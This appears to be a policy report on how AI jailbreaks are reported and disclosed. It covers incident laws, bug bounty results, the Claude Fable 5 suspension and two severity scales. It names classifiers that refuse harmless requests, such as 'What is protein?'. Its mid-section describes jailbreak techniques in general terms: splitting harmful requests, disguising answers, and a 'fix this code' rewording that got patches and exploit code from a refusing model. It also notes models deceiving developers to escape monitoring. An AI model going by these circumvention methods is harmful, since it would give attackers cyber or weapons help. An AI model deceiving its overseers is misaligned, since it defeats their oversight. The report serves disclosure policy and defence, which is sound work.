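When a jailbreak works on many developers' models, or a product combines one company's software with another's model, the person who finds the flaw often can't tell which company is responsible. Anthropic asks finders to report separately to each affected organisation and promises not to prevent this. A flaw like the ones in CERT/CC's notice would therefore require up to eight reports, each under a different set of rules.

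*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and others, 2025) proposes a standard format for reporting AI flaws, broader disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Piao and colleagues similarly recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports or tell researchers whose model it is.

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed that developers tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. This could warn other closed developers quickly, but it might not inform the public. It would also be hard to include everyone who runs an open-weight model, since telling thousands of people about a risk is close to publishing it.

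Companies have reason to be wary of a broad reporting system, because their staff must read every report and try to reproduce the flaw. AI tools also make it easy to produce plausible reports of flaws that don't exist. Anthropic's bounty rules require a working demonstration and allow the company to dismiss theoretical reports written by AI. A shared system could send one bad report to eight companies, although a shared format would make each report easier to check.

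### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU has two relevant laws, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act.

| Law | What the company must report | Who receives the report | What the public learns | Open-weight models |
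|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Annual summaries without names, from 2027 | No exemption |
| New York: RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The office's annual reports | No general exemption |
| EU: AI Act and its code | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication of reports | No exemption for models with systemic risk |
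| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours | A national cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Companies must warn affected users, and from December 2027 publish flaws they have fixed | Exempts free, open-source software supplied non-commercially |

The first three laws concern incidents much more than flaws. California's definition of an incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by someone stealing a model's weights or by a developer losing control of a model. No injury is required in one case, when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The deception must make a catastrophe materially more likely and must occur outside a test designed to provoke it. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak for biology and tells only the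 developer, the developer doesn't have to report it to California.

Large developers must also publish their approach to catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a major new model. These documents can reveal that flaws exist, as when OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks. But a developer can meet the requirement without listing each flaw.

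The EU's code of practice has stricter rules on stolen weights than California does. A developer that signs it agrees to report within five days any serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights, even if nobody has been hurt.

Signatories of the code also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. A signatory may normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days, less than half the customary 90 days, unless publishing would materially increase the danger. It is unclear whether people in a private bounty would count as independent evaluators, so the code may not override agreements like Anthropic's. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

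The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring vendors to report flaws. Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to report a vulnerability once they learn that attackers are exploiting it. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to maintain a coordinated disclosure policy and publish information about flaws after they release a fix, but they may withhold the details until users have had a chance to install it.

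This law was designed for products that people install or buy. It would normally cover a coding tool that runs on a customer's computer, such as OpenAI's Codex, and the online services the tool needs to work. It would generally not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. It is less clear whether a file of model weights counts as software under the law. Jailbreaks fit the law's definitions poorly, because the person exploiting the flaw is usually a customer using their own account.

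Developers of open and closed models may not file the same number of reports, even where they have the same duty to report. The developer of a closed model may find an attack in its own records, but the developer of an open-weight model can't report an incident unless someone else, such as the police, reveals it.

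## What have bug bounties found, and how much of it was published?

Anthropic has been paying outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks since 2024, and they have found at least six. The company has published how many they found and roughly how the methods worked. OpenAI has run similar searches since July 2025 but hasn't said in its announcements whether anyone has won a bounty.

### The searches for universal jailbreaks

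Anthropic's bug bounties test its Constitutional Classifiers, AI models that screen users' messages to Claude and its replies. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Participants get eight or ten forbidden questions and try to find one method that makes Claude answer all of them in detail. OpenAI's biology bounties set much the same task, with ten questions in 2025 and five in 2026.

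| Target | Who could enter | Effort | Top prize | Universal jailbreaks found | What participants could publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: prototype classifiers, 2024 | 405 invited people | about 4,720 hours | $15,000 | 0 | not stated |
| Anthropic: public demonstration, February 2025 | anyone | about 3,700 hours | $20,000 | 1, plus a borderline case | whatever Anthropic's disclosure policy allowed |
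| Anthropic: classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | invited people | 695,000 queries | $25,000 | 4 | not stated |
| Anthropic: classifiers on Claude Opus 4, first version | invited people | 226,000 queries | at least $25,000 | 1 | not stated |
| Anthropic: classifiers on Claude Opus 4, second version | invited people | 569,000 queries | $35,000 | 0 | not stated |
| Anthropic: classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | accepted applicants | 1,736 hours, 198,000 queries | $35,000 | 0 | only that they took part, under the March 2026 terms |
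| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5, before release | outside testers | more than 1,000 hours | not stated | 0 | not stated |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | vetted applicants | not stated | $25,000 | not stated | nothing they found |
| OpenAI: GPT-5, September 2025 | vetted applicants | not stated | $25,000 | not stated | nothing they found |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5, April 2026 | vetted applicants | not stated | $25,000, later $50,000 | not stated | nothing they found |

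*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the test of the prototype. About 183 of the people Anthropic invited took an active part, and they submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic still paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes. The prototype was too strict to sell because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

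One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a software error that let Claude keep writing for up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the answer, and didn't count it against the classifiers. But an attacker could have used the error, so the zero in the table leaves out a flaw in the system.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part in the public demonstration, which used questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

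The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough to be harmful, while a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have updated them or investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

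*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the next four systems in the table. The four universal jailbreaks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably came from the $25,000 programme Anthropic ran in May 2025, which tested classifiers on the same model (Anthropic, 2025).

A "high-risk vulnerability" was a method that got answers to at least six of the eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. Participants found 13 of these in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system and one in the Sonnet 4.5 system. The number found per query fell by almost three-quarters.

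Some of the fall could be luck. If the newer system had been no better than the older one, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is weaker for universal jailbreaks, because a system no better than the older one would have had none about 32% of the time. Anthropic had also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards in between. The newer classifiers are probably better, but the bounty results alone don't show it.

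The bounty on Claude Fable 5 also ended without a universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. 0DIN had working jailbreaks for the same model but doesn't say that any of them were universal, so the two accounts are consistent.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

Suppose that people searching a system find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that T hours of searching turn up none is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. So if nobody has found one after T hours, we can be 95% confident that

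r < 3/T

| Search with no winner | Hours | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, before release | 1,000 | one per 330 hours |
| Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,736 | one per 580 hours |
| Prototype classifiers | 4,720 | one per 1,570 hours |

Doubling the hours of searching would halve the highest plausible rate, much as doubling the testing time halves the failure rate in Anderson's model of software. Sharma and colleagues estimated the prototype's 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the last figure in the table could be from one per 1,080 hours to one per 2,470.

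These limits are only modestly reassuring. If the true rate for the Sonnet 4.5 classifiers were one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, ten people working full time would find one in about a week and a half on average.

The prototype may not have been harder to break than the system in the public demonstration, even though participants found no universal jailbreak in it. Participants in the demonstration found one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, the 4,720 hours spent searching the prototype would produce none about 28% of the time.

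The formula also gives every hour the same chance of success, whoever is searching. The 183 active participants in the prototype test averaged about 26 hours each, but the only universal jailbreak anyone found in the first Opus 4 system took 100 hours. If a method takes one person 100 hours to develop, people who each stop after 26 will probably miss it, however many of them there are.

Skill matters at least as much. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the second Opus 4 system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Without that footnote, a reader could easily have taken the bounty's result as a sign that the system was secure.

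It is hard to predict who will be good at red teaming. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer in Gray Swan's original public contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. A programme that admits only applicants with a record in security or biology might have rejected the lawyer.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do such work, because attacking AI agents takes more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot. If he is right, more prizes may go unclaimed even if the systems get no safer.

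The size of the prize affects who enters and how long they keep trying. Anthropic's payments averaged about $20 per hour of searching in the prototype test and about $15 in the demonstration, where most participants earned nothing. Some people take part for the challenge or the reputation, but a skilled security researcher could probably earn more elsewhere, and a criminal with a working jailbreak may gain more from using it than from reporting it.

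Payment rules can also lead participants to stop searching early. In the prototype test, an answer earned full credit if it had half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, so participants had little reason to seek a more detailed one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced more powerful attacks.

OpenAI pays its full prize only to the first person with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic's standing programme pays only for new ones. These rules make sense on a limited budget, but they discourage the duplicate reports needed to estimate, by capture-recapture, how many flaws remain unfound.

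### What OpenAI pays for other flaws

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which began in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's example is a jailbreak that makes a model use rude language or return information anyone could easily find with a search engine. Quinn reports that the programme pays up to $7,500 for flaws in OpenAI's agents. That July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the prize in its separate biology bounty to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak and made that bounty an ongoing private programme.

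The largest payments are for ordinary security flaws. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that OpenAI raised its maximum bounty from $20,000 to $100,000. Then, in November 2026, OpenAI added bonuses that can bring the total to about $172,000, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains how the bonuses multiply. An exceptional flaw earns $100,000, which OpenAI multiplies by 1.30 if the flaw is in a new feature, by 1.15 for a high-quality report, and by a further 1.15 for a researcher at the top loyalty level:

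$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The $172,000 figure is OpenAI's illustration of what a researcher could earn, not a payment it has made, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. In another of OpenAI's examples, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, including bonuses. Before the increase, a company called Parameter Labs got $5,000 for a flaw that let it read private chats.

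Higher rewards will probably bring in more reports, and the bonus for new features should lead researchers to focus more on those features. A rise in valid reports in 2027 therefore wouldn't show that OpenAI's products had become less secure.

### Bounties for open systems

OpenAI took a more public approach with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open-weight models. In August 2025 it held a red-teaming challenge with a $500,000 prize fund on Kaggle, a data science competition website. Anyone could enter. OpenAI asked for previously unreported flaws and promised to publish a report and a set of tests based on the findings it confirmed.

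Secrecy would have been harder to justify for this challenge, since OpenAI could neither monitor nor repair the copies of the model that people had downloaded. Publishing the findings at least lets those who run the model add their own protections and helps other developers avoid the same mistakes. But the challenge covered many kinds of flaw, so its results can't be compared directly with those of a search for universal jailbreaks in biology.

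The huntr platform pays for reports of flaws in open-source AI software and in file formats for sharing models. Confirmed reports normally become public, often with a CVE number. Most concern ordinary programming mistakes rather than jailbreaks. For example, a tool might run an attacker's code when it loads a file.

Open-source projects can't always afford a bounty, and someone also has to sort through the reports it brings in. Clubic reports that curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its programme in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, many of them written with AI. OpenAI can more easily pay staff to sort through such reports than a small volunteer project can. If other projects also end their bounties, fewer people may search open software for flaws, and that alone could make its public record look better.

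Contests that test closed models can also be open to the public. In October 2026 Gray Swan began its largest competition so far, with $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections that hijack AI agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Gray Swan also runs private contests for leading developers, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards. Participants in the private contests must sign non-disclosure agreements.

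Gray Swan's first public competition, in September 2024, is one of the few that tested open-weight and closed models together. According to Fredrikson, participants often broke Chinese open-weight models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled participants could usually break those too within about a day. Fredrikson attributes the difference to the money and attention that OpenAI and Anthropic had put into their safeguards, and AISI explains its own results in much the same way.

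### How much should bounties publish?

Anthropic's delay in publishing bounty results has varied. It published the results of the public demonstration on 13 February 2025, within a week of the first success, and later named the winners. The $25,000 programme ended on 18 May 2025, but the figures for the system it tested came out in January 2026. If the four universal jailbreaks did come from that programme, the public learned of them almost eight months after it ended.

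OpenAI has published much less. The terms of its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. When OpenAI announced a doubled prize in July 2026, it didn't say whether anyone had won the original one. It may have doubled the prize because nobody had won and it wanted to attract better attackers, or because several people had won and it wanted more reports like theirs.

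There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret. The company may not be able to fix the underlying weakness quickly, and anyone who knew the method could use it in the meantime. After participants got past Anthropic's older classifiers by splitting up harmful requests or disguising the answers, Anthropic replaced the classifier that read only the user's message with one that reads the question and answer together, which takes longer than blocking one prompt. The answers may also contain dangerous information, even if the jailbreak no longer works.

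Anthropic builds this reasoning into its draft scale for rating cyberattack jailbreaks. A technique that is already public gets the highest score for how easily attackers could obtain it, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Anthropic accepts in the same document that publishing ordinary software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. The two positions are compatible because a specific bug is usually easier to remove than a jailbreak.

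Secrecy is harder to defend when other companies' models have the same flaw, as with the jailbreaks in CERT/CC's notice. Anthropic's standing programme requires participants who find a similar flaw to get the company's consent before telling Google or OpenAI. Anthropic could warn them itself, but outsiders would have no way of knowing whether it had.

Publication also lets people check a company's claims. Outsiders know about two problems with how Anthropic judged the results of its demonstration because Anthropic described them. Anthropic decided which of the four successful methods counted as universal, and a different judge might have counted two instead of one. Its automatic grader also made mistakes, although Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions.

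Under the terms of the standing programme, Anthropic alone decides what to publish. Participants may say only that the programme exists and that they took part, while Anthropic may publish anything they submit. It has reported bad results as well as good ones. But under the same terms, another company could announce only the searches that nobody won, and participants who knew of other results would have to stay silent.

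The arguments for secrecy apply to prompts, dangerous answers and perhaps the test questions, but much less to how many people searched, how long they spent, how many succeeded and when. News that someone had won might encourage other attackers, but it wouldn't reveal the method, and Anthropic announced its 2025 winner with only a general description of the methods. Companies could publish these numbers and dates for every bounty and give the prompts in confidence to other affected developers and to a government tester such as AISI. Outsiders still couldn't repeat the attacks, but they would know when each flaw was found and could tell a bounty with no winner from one whose winner had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

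## What did the suspension of Claude Fable 5 show about reporting a jailbreak?

In June 2026, a report of a single jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, a closed model, three days after its release, and Anthropic switched the model off for all customers. The company and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed scale for rating severity. AI companies have since drafted two. On both scales, a jailbreak's rating depends on what it adds to the tools attackers already have, so the rating can fall as those tools improve, even if nobody fixes the flaw.

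### From the release to the suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A small group of cyber defenders got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. A spokesperson said in Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* that the difference between the two was "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow".

Classifiers screened requests to Fable 5 and passed suspicious ones to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic figures reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Some of the flagged requests were harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes setting off the safeguards by asking "What is protein?"

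Almost immediately afterwards, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, with screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. The answers that weren't from Fable 5 may have come from Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that the classifiers flag. Anthropic also said that its review of recent usage had found no case of anyone getting past the safeguards to dangerous material.

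The jailbreak that led to the suspension came from researchers at Amazon, which also sells access to Claude through its cloud service. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review software with known vulnerabilities for security issues. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it wrote patches, which required finding the vulnerabilities. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability.

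Amazon's findings reached the Trump administration, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed them with the White House by phone. On Friday 12 June the government issued an export control order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone the same day.

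On 26 June the government let a limited set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's return and fallout* quotes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that talks with Anthropic had made "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

The public learned of the jailbreak three days after the model's release and could read a fairly detailed description of it by 15 June. Most of the earlier cases took months to become public. But this flaw became public through a government order rather than coordinated disclosure.

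It is unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), dated 12 June, that it had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order, so it had the report by that evening at the latest. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls, according to a Tom's Hardware headline cited in *Fable 5 is back* (2026). Anthropic could have refused in good faith if it considered the behaviour harmless.

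### How serious was it?

The government has said little in public about its reasons. Anthropic says the order included no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to Resilient Cyber, the worry is that national security is at risk if people can get a leading model to produce tools for cyberattacks. Anthropic had told Semafor that Fable 5 without safeguards would be "exceptionally strong" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An easy way past those safeguards was therefore a reason for concern, even if the first demonstration was minor.

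Anthropic replied that attackers had gained nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models found every vulnerability in Amazon's report. These included Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak like this were enough reason to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one.

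Anthropic also said that the jailbreak had reached only what it calls the safety margin. Its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore reach only material that Anthropic would have been willing to allow. Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from universal ones and from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour.

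This distinction is reasonable, but outsiders can't easily apply it. They see only that the model refused a request and then complied when someone reworded it. To tell whether Anthropic really wanted to prevent that answer, they need to know where the margin ends. Anthropic didn't publish a detailed list of what its classifiers should and shouldn't block until after the suspension.

Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a former Microsoft security expert, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She agreed that the jailbreak was easy but didn't think it justified the controls. She argued that defenders need AI models to fix bugs, explain why the fixes matter and write tests for them, which she called "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security".

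Alex Stamos, then chief security officer at the startup Corridor, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals signed it, including Moussouris. They said that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and writing exploits, and that GPT-5.5, Kimi and other Claude models could review code in a similar way.

These arguments apply more to what Amazon demonstrated than to what its technique could do. The researchers used known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic describes as relatively simple, so it isn't surprising that weaker models found them too. A more informative test would use the same technique on code with vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find. If Fable 5 patched those as well, the jailbreak would have given attackers a new capability. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities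 unique to Mythos, but the comparison it describes covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

The choice of reviewer also became part of the dispute. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said hiring Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", may have inflamed tensions and helped bring about the controls. Either way, a review by someone the company chose was unlikely to settle its argument with the government.

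### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise Amazon's technique, and says it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't measure how often the classifier would stop other techniques.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic hasn't said how many more. Even a small increase could matter to programmers. If Fable 5 handled a million coding sessions a day, an increase of one percentage point would interrupt 10,000 more of them.

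Moussouris had written that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model less useful for defence. The result supports at least the second claim. A programmer who wants to repair code and an attacker looking for flaws in it can send exactly the same request, and a classifier that processes only the request and the answer can't always distinguish between them.

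Blocking the request may not achieve much in the cases Amazon tested, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. The new classifier is more useful if it also stops people from using the technique to find vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 would miss.

Much of the favourable evidence comes from Anthropic:

| Claim | Who has made it |
|---|---|
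| Amazon's researchers used known vulnerabilities | Anthropic and Moussouris |
| Weaker models can find the same vulnerabilities | Anthropic; the open letter makes a similar claim about code review in general |
| Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June | Anthropic |
| The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time | Anthropic |
| The government reviewed Fable 5 before lifting the controls | Anthropic and Lutnick |
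| CAISI considers the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic |

Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were strong. In Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*, Lutnick said only that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5". FAR.AI's test in July gives some independent support, since none of its 1,500 attacks on Fable 5 was a universal jailbreak.

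Anthropic also changed how it receives reports. It opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, and said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and let officials test its fixes, but made no similar promise to tell the public.

A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, so both work with people who make such reports. Amazon's researchers had a chief executive who could speak to the White House, but independent researchers usually have no such option when a company dismisses their report.

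### Two scales for rating jailbreaks

Security teams have long rated software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but jailbreaks had no widely accepted equivalent. At the start of July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

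In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Tom's Hardware calls the two documents "strikingly similar" but says it couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Both scales cover only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

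| What assessors consider | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond existing tools | Capability gain, up to 4 points | Capability gain, 0 to 3 |
| How many kinds of task it works on | Breadth | Capability scope, 0 to 3 |
| How little effort and skill it takes to use | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment, 0 to 3 |
| How easily an attacker could find or obtain it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery, 0 to 3 |
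| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

Under Anthropic's draft, assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can then raise that level, for example if the jailbreak has no near-term fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces a textbook example of a database attack gets CJS-0.

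Capability gain matters most in both systems. Under Anthropic's draft, an assessor who scores it at zero stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. The Forum also uses capability gain to limit how high or low the final rating can go. It adds that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that companies should deal with it through their ordinary policies.

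By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would presumably be rated CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same things. The government might have rated it differently, since using a scale can't settle a disagreement about what a technique could do on harder targets. But using one would at least have made it clear to both sides that they disagreed about this.

Resilient Cyber also objects that people may not trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models it applies to. It suggests handing the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance. OWASP is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, a project that Resilient Cyber's author helped found.

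The other objection is that the same jailbreak can do far more damage in one product than in another. Getting past the safeguards of a customer service chatbot is less serious than doing the same to an agent that controls a company's servers. CVSS has a similar weakness. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that companies did no better choosing what to patch by CVSS severity alone than choosing at random. Organisations can adjust the scores for their own circumstances, but most never do.

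### One jailbreak, scored at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the draft with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in a widely used piece of open-source software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the vulnerability in December 2021, when it became public, but every vulnerability scanner can find it today.

Suppose that the jailbreak finds only this vulnerability, takes a lot of skill to use, and is known only to a trusted researcher who has kept it confidential. An assessor might score it like this:

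| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | not scored |
| Result | 5 points | CJS-0 |

Only the scores for ease of weaponisation and for capability gain in 2021 are matters of judgement here. Under Anthropic's rules, a technique scores zero for breadth if it works on only one vulnerability, and zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. In 2021 the assessor could also have raised the final level, because Anthropic lists finding a new critical vulnerability in widely used software as a reason to do so.

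The model gives the same answer to the same prompt today as it did in 2021, and its safeguards are no better. The rating has fallen to zero because other tools now match the model.

### How open models lower the ratings of closed ones

Open-weight models are among the tools that can catch up. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. By September an open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had strong abilities of the same kind. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable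 open-weight model.

If someone had found a jailbreak in June that let attackers use Fable 5 to build such attacks, it would have scored highly for capability gain. If they found it in October instead, it would earn points only for what Fable 5 could do that GLM-5.3 could not.

This makes sense if the aim is to decide what to fix first. An attacker who can download GLM-5.3 gains little from a jailbreak that gives them the same abilities, so a company with limited staff should deal first with the jailbreaks that add the most. But even when a large open-weight model is available to download, running it takes expensive hardware and some technical skill, so many attackers might still find a jailbroken chatbot easier to use.

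The method also has a problem when several models share a weakness. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and each model has a jailbreak that unlocks the same kind of attack. If assessors count each jailbroken model as an existing tool when they assess the other, both jailbreaks have a capability gain of zero. Neither company then has an urgent reason to fix its model, although attackers would lose the ability if both did. This could happen under the Forum's framework because the comparison can include other models with weak safeguards, as Tom's Hardware notes.

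The companies behind closed models can at least reverse this. If both improve their safeguards, attackers will have fewer tools, and a new jailbreak would score higher again. Nobody can recall GLM-5.3 from the people who have downloaded it, so it will count as an existing tool from now on.

Jailbreaks of an open-weight model might get the lowest severity ratings of all. People can usually fine-tune the model's safeguards away, so a new jailbreak may add nothing to what they could already do, and assessors could rate most of its jailbreaks zero. A count of severe jailbreaks would then make the open model look safer than a closed one, and closed models would seem to improve each time a more capable open model came out.

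### What confidentiality does to the score

A jailbreak's rating in Anthropic's draft also depends on who knows about it. If one researcher reports a jailbreak privately and another posts the same one online, the posted one gets a higher score for discoverability. The posted jailbreak needs faster attention, since any attacker can copy it. But a low score for the private report could delay the fix, because Anthropic proposes to use the ratings to decide how it responds.

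A low score also does not reflect the chance that someone else has already found the jailbreak, which is high for a technique as simple as Amazon's. Anthropic gives full marks to public techniques and to any so easy to find that they might as well be public. Amazon's technique, a request to fix some code, arguably qualified for both full marks and zero before Moussouris described it, because any programmer might have typed it by accident but few people outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government knew that it worked as a jailbreak.

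The Forum's version seems to handle this better. According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak scores zero for ease of discovery if finding it takes a lot of money, special access or specialised equipment, and three if anyone can look it up. Amazon's technique needed none of those, so it shouldn't score zero even while it was secret.

A company whose bounty program bars researchers from publishing their jailbreaks would tend to have lower discoverability scores than one that lets them publish, even if the jailbreaks were identical. If companies ever paid bounties according to these scores, a researcher could earn more by letting a technique become public before reporting it.

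A confidential technique can still be known to a fairly large number of people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that the Forum's members share vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks with one another. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that staff at half a dozen companies had read about might still count as confidential and score zero for discoverability.

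## What happens after a flaw is reported?

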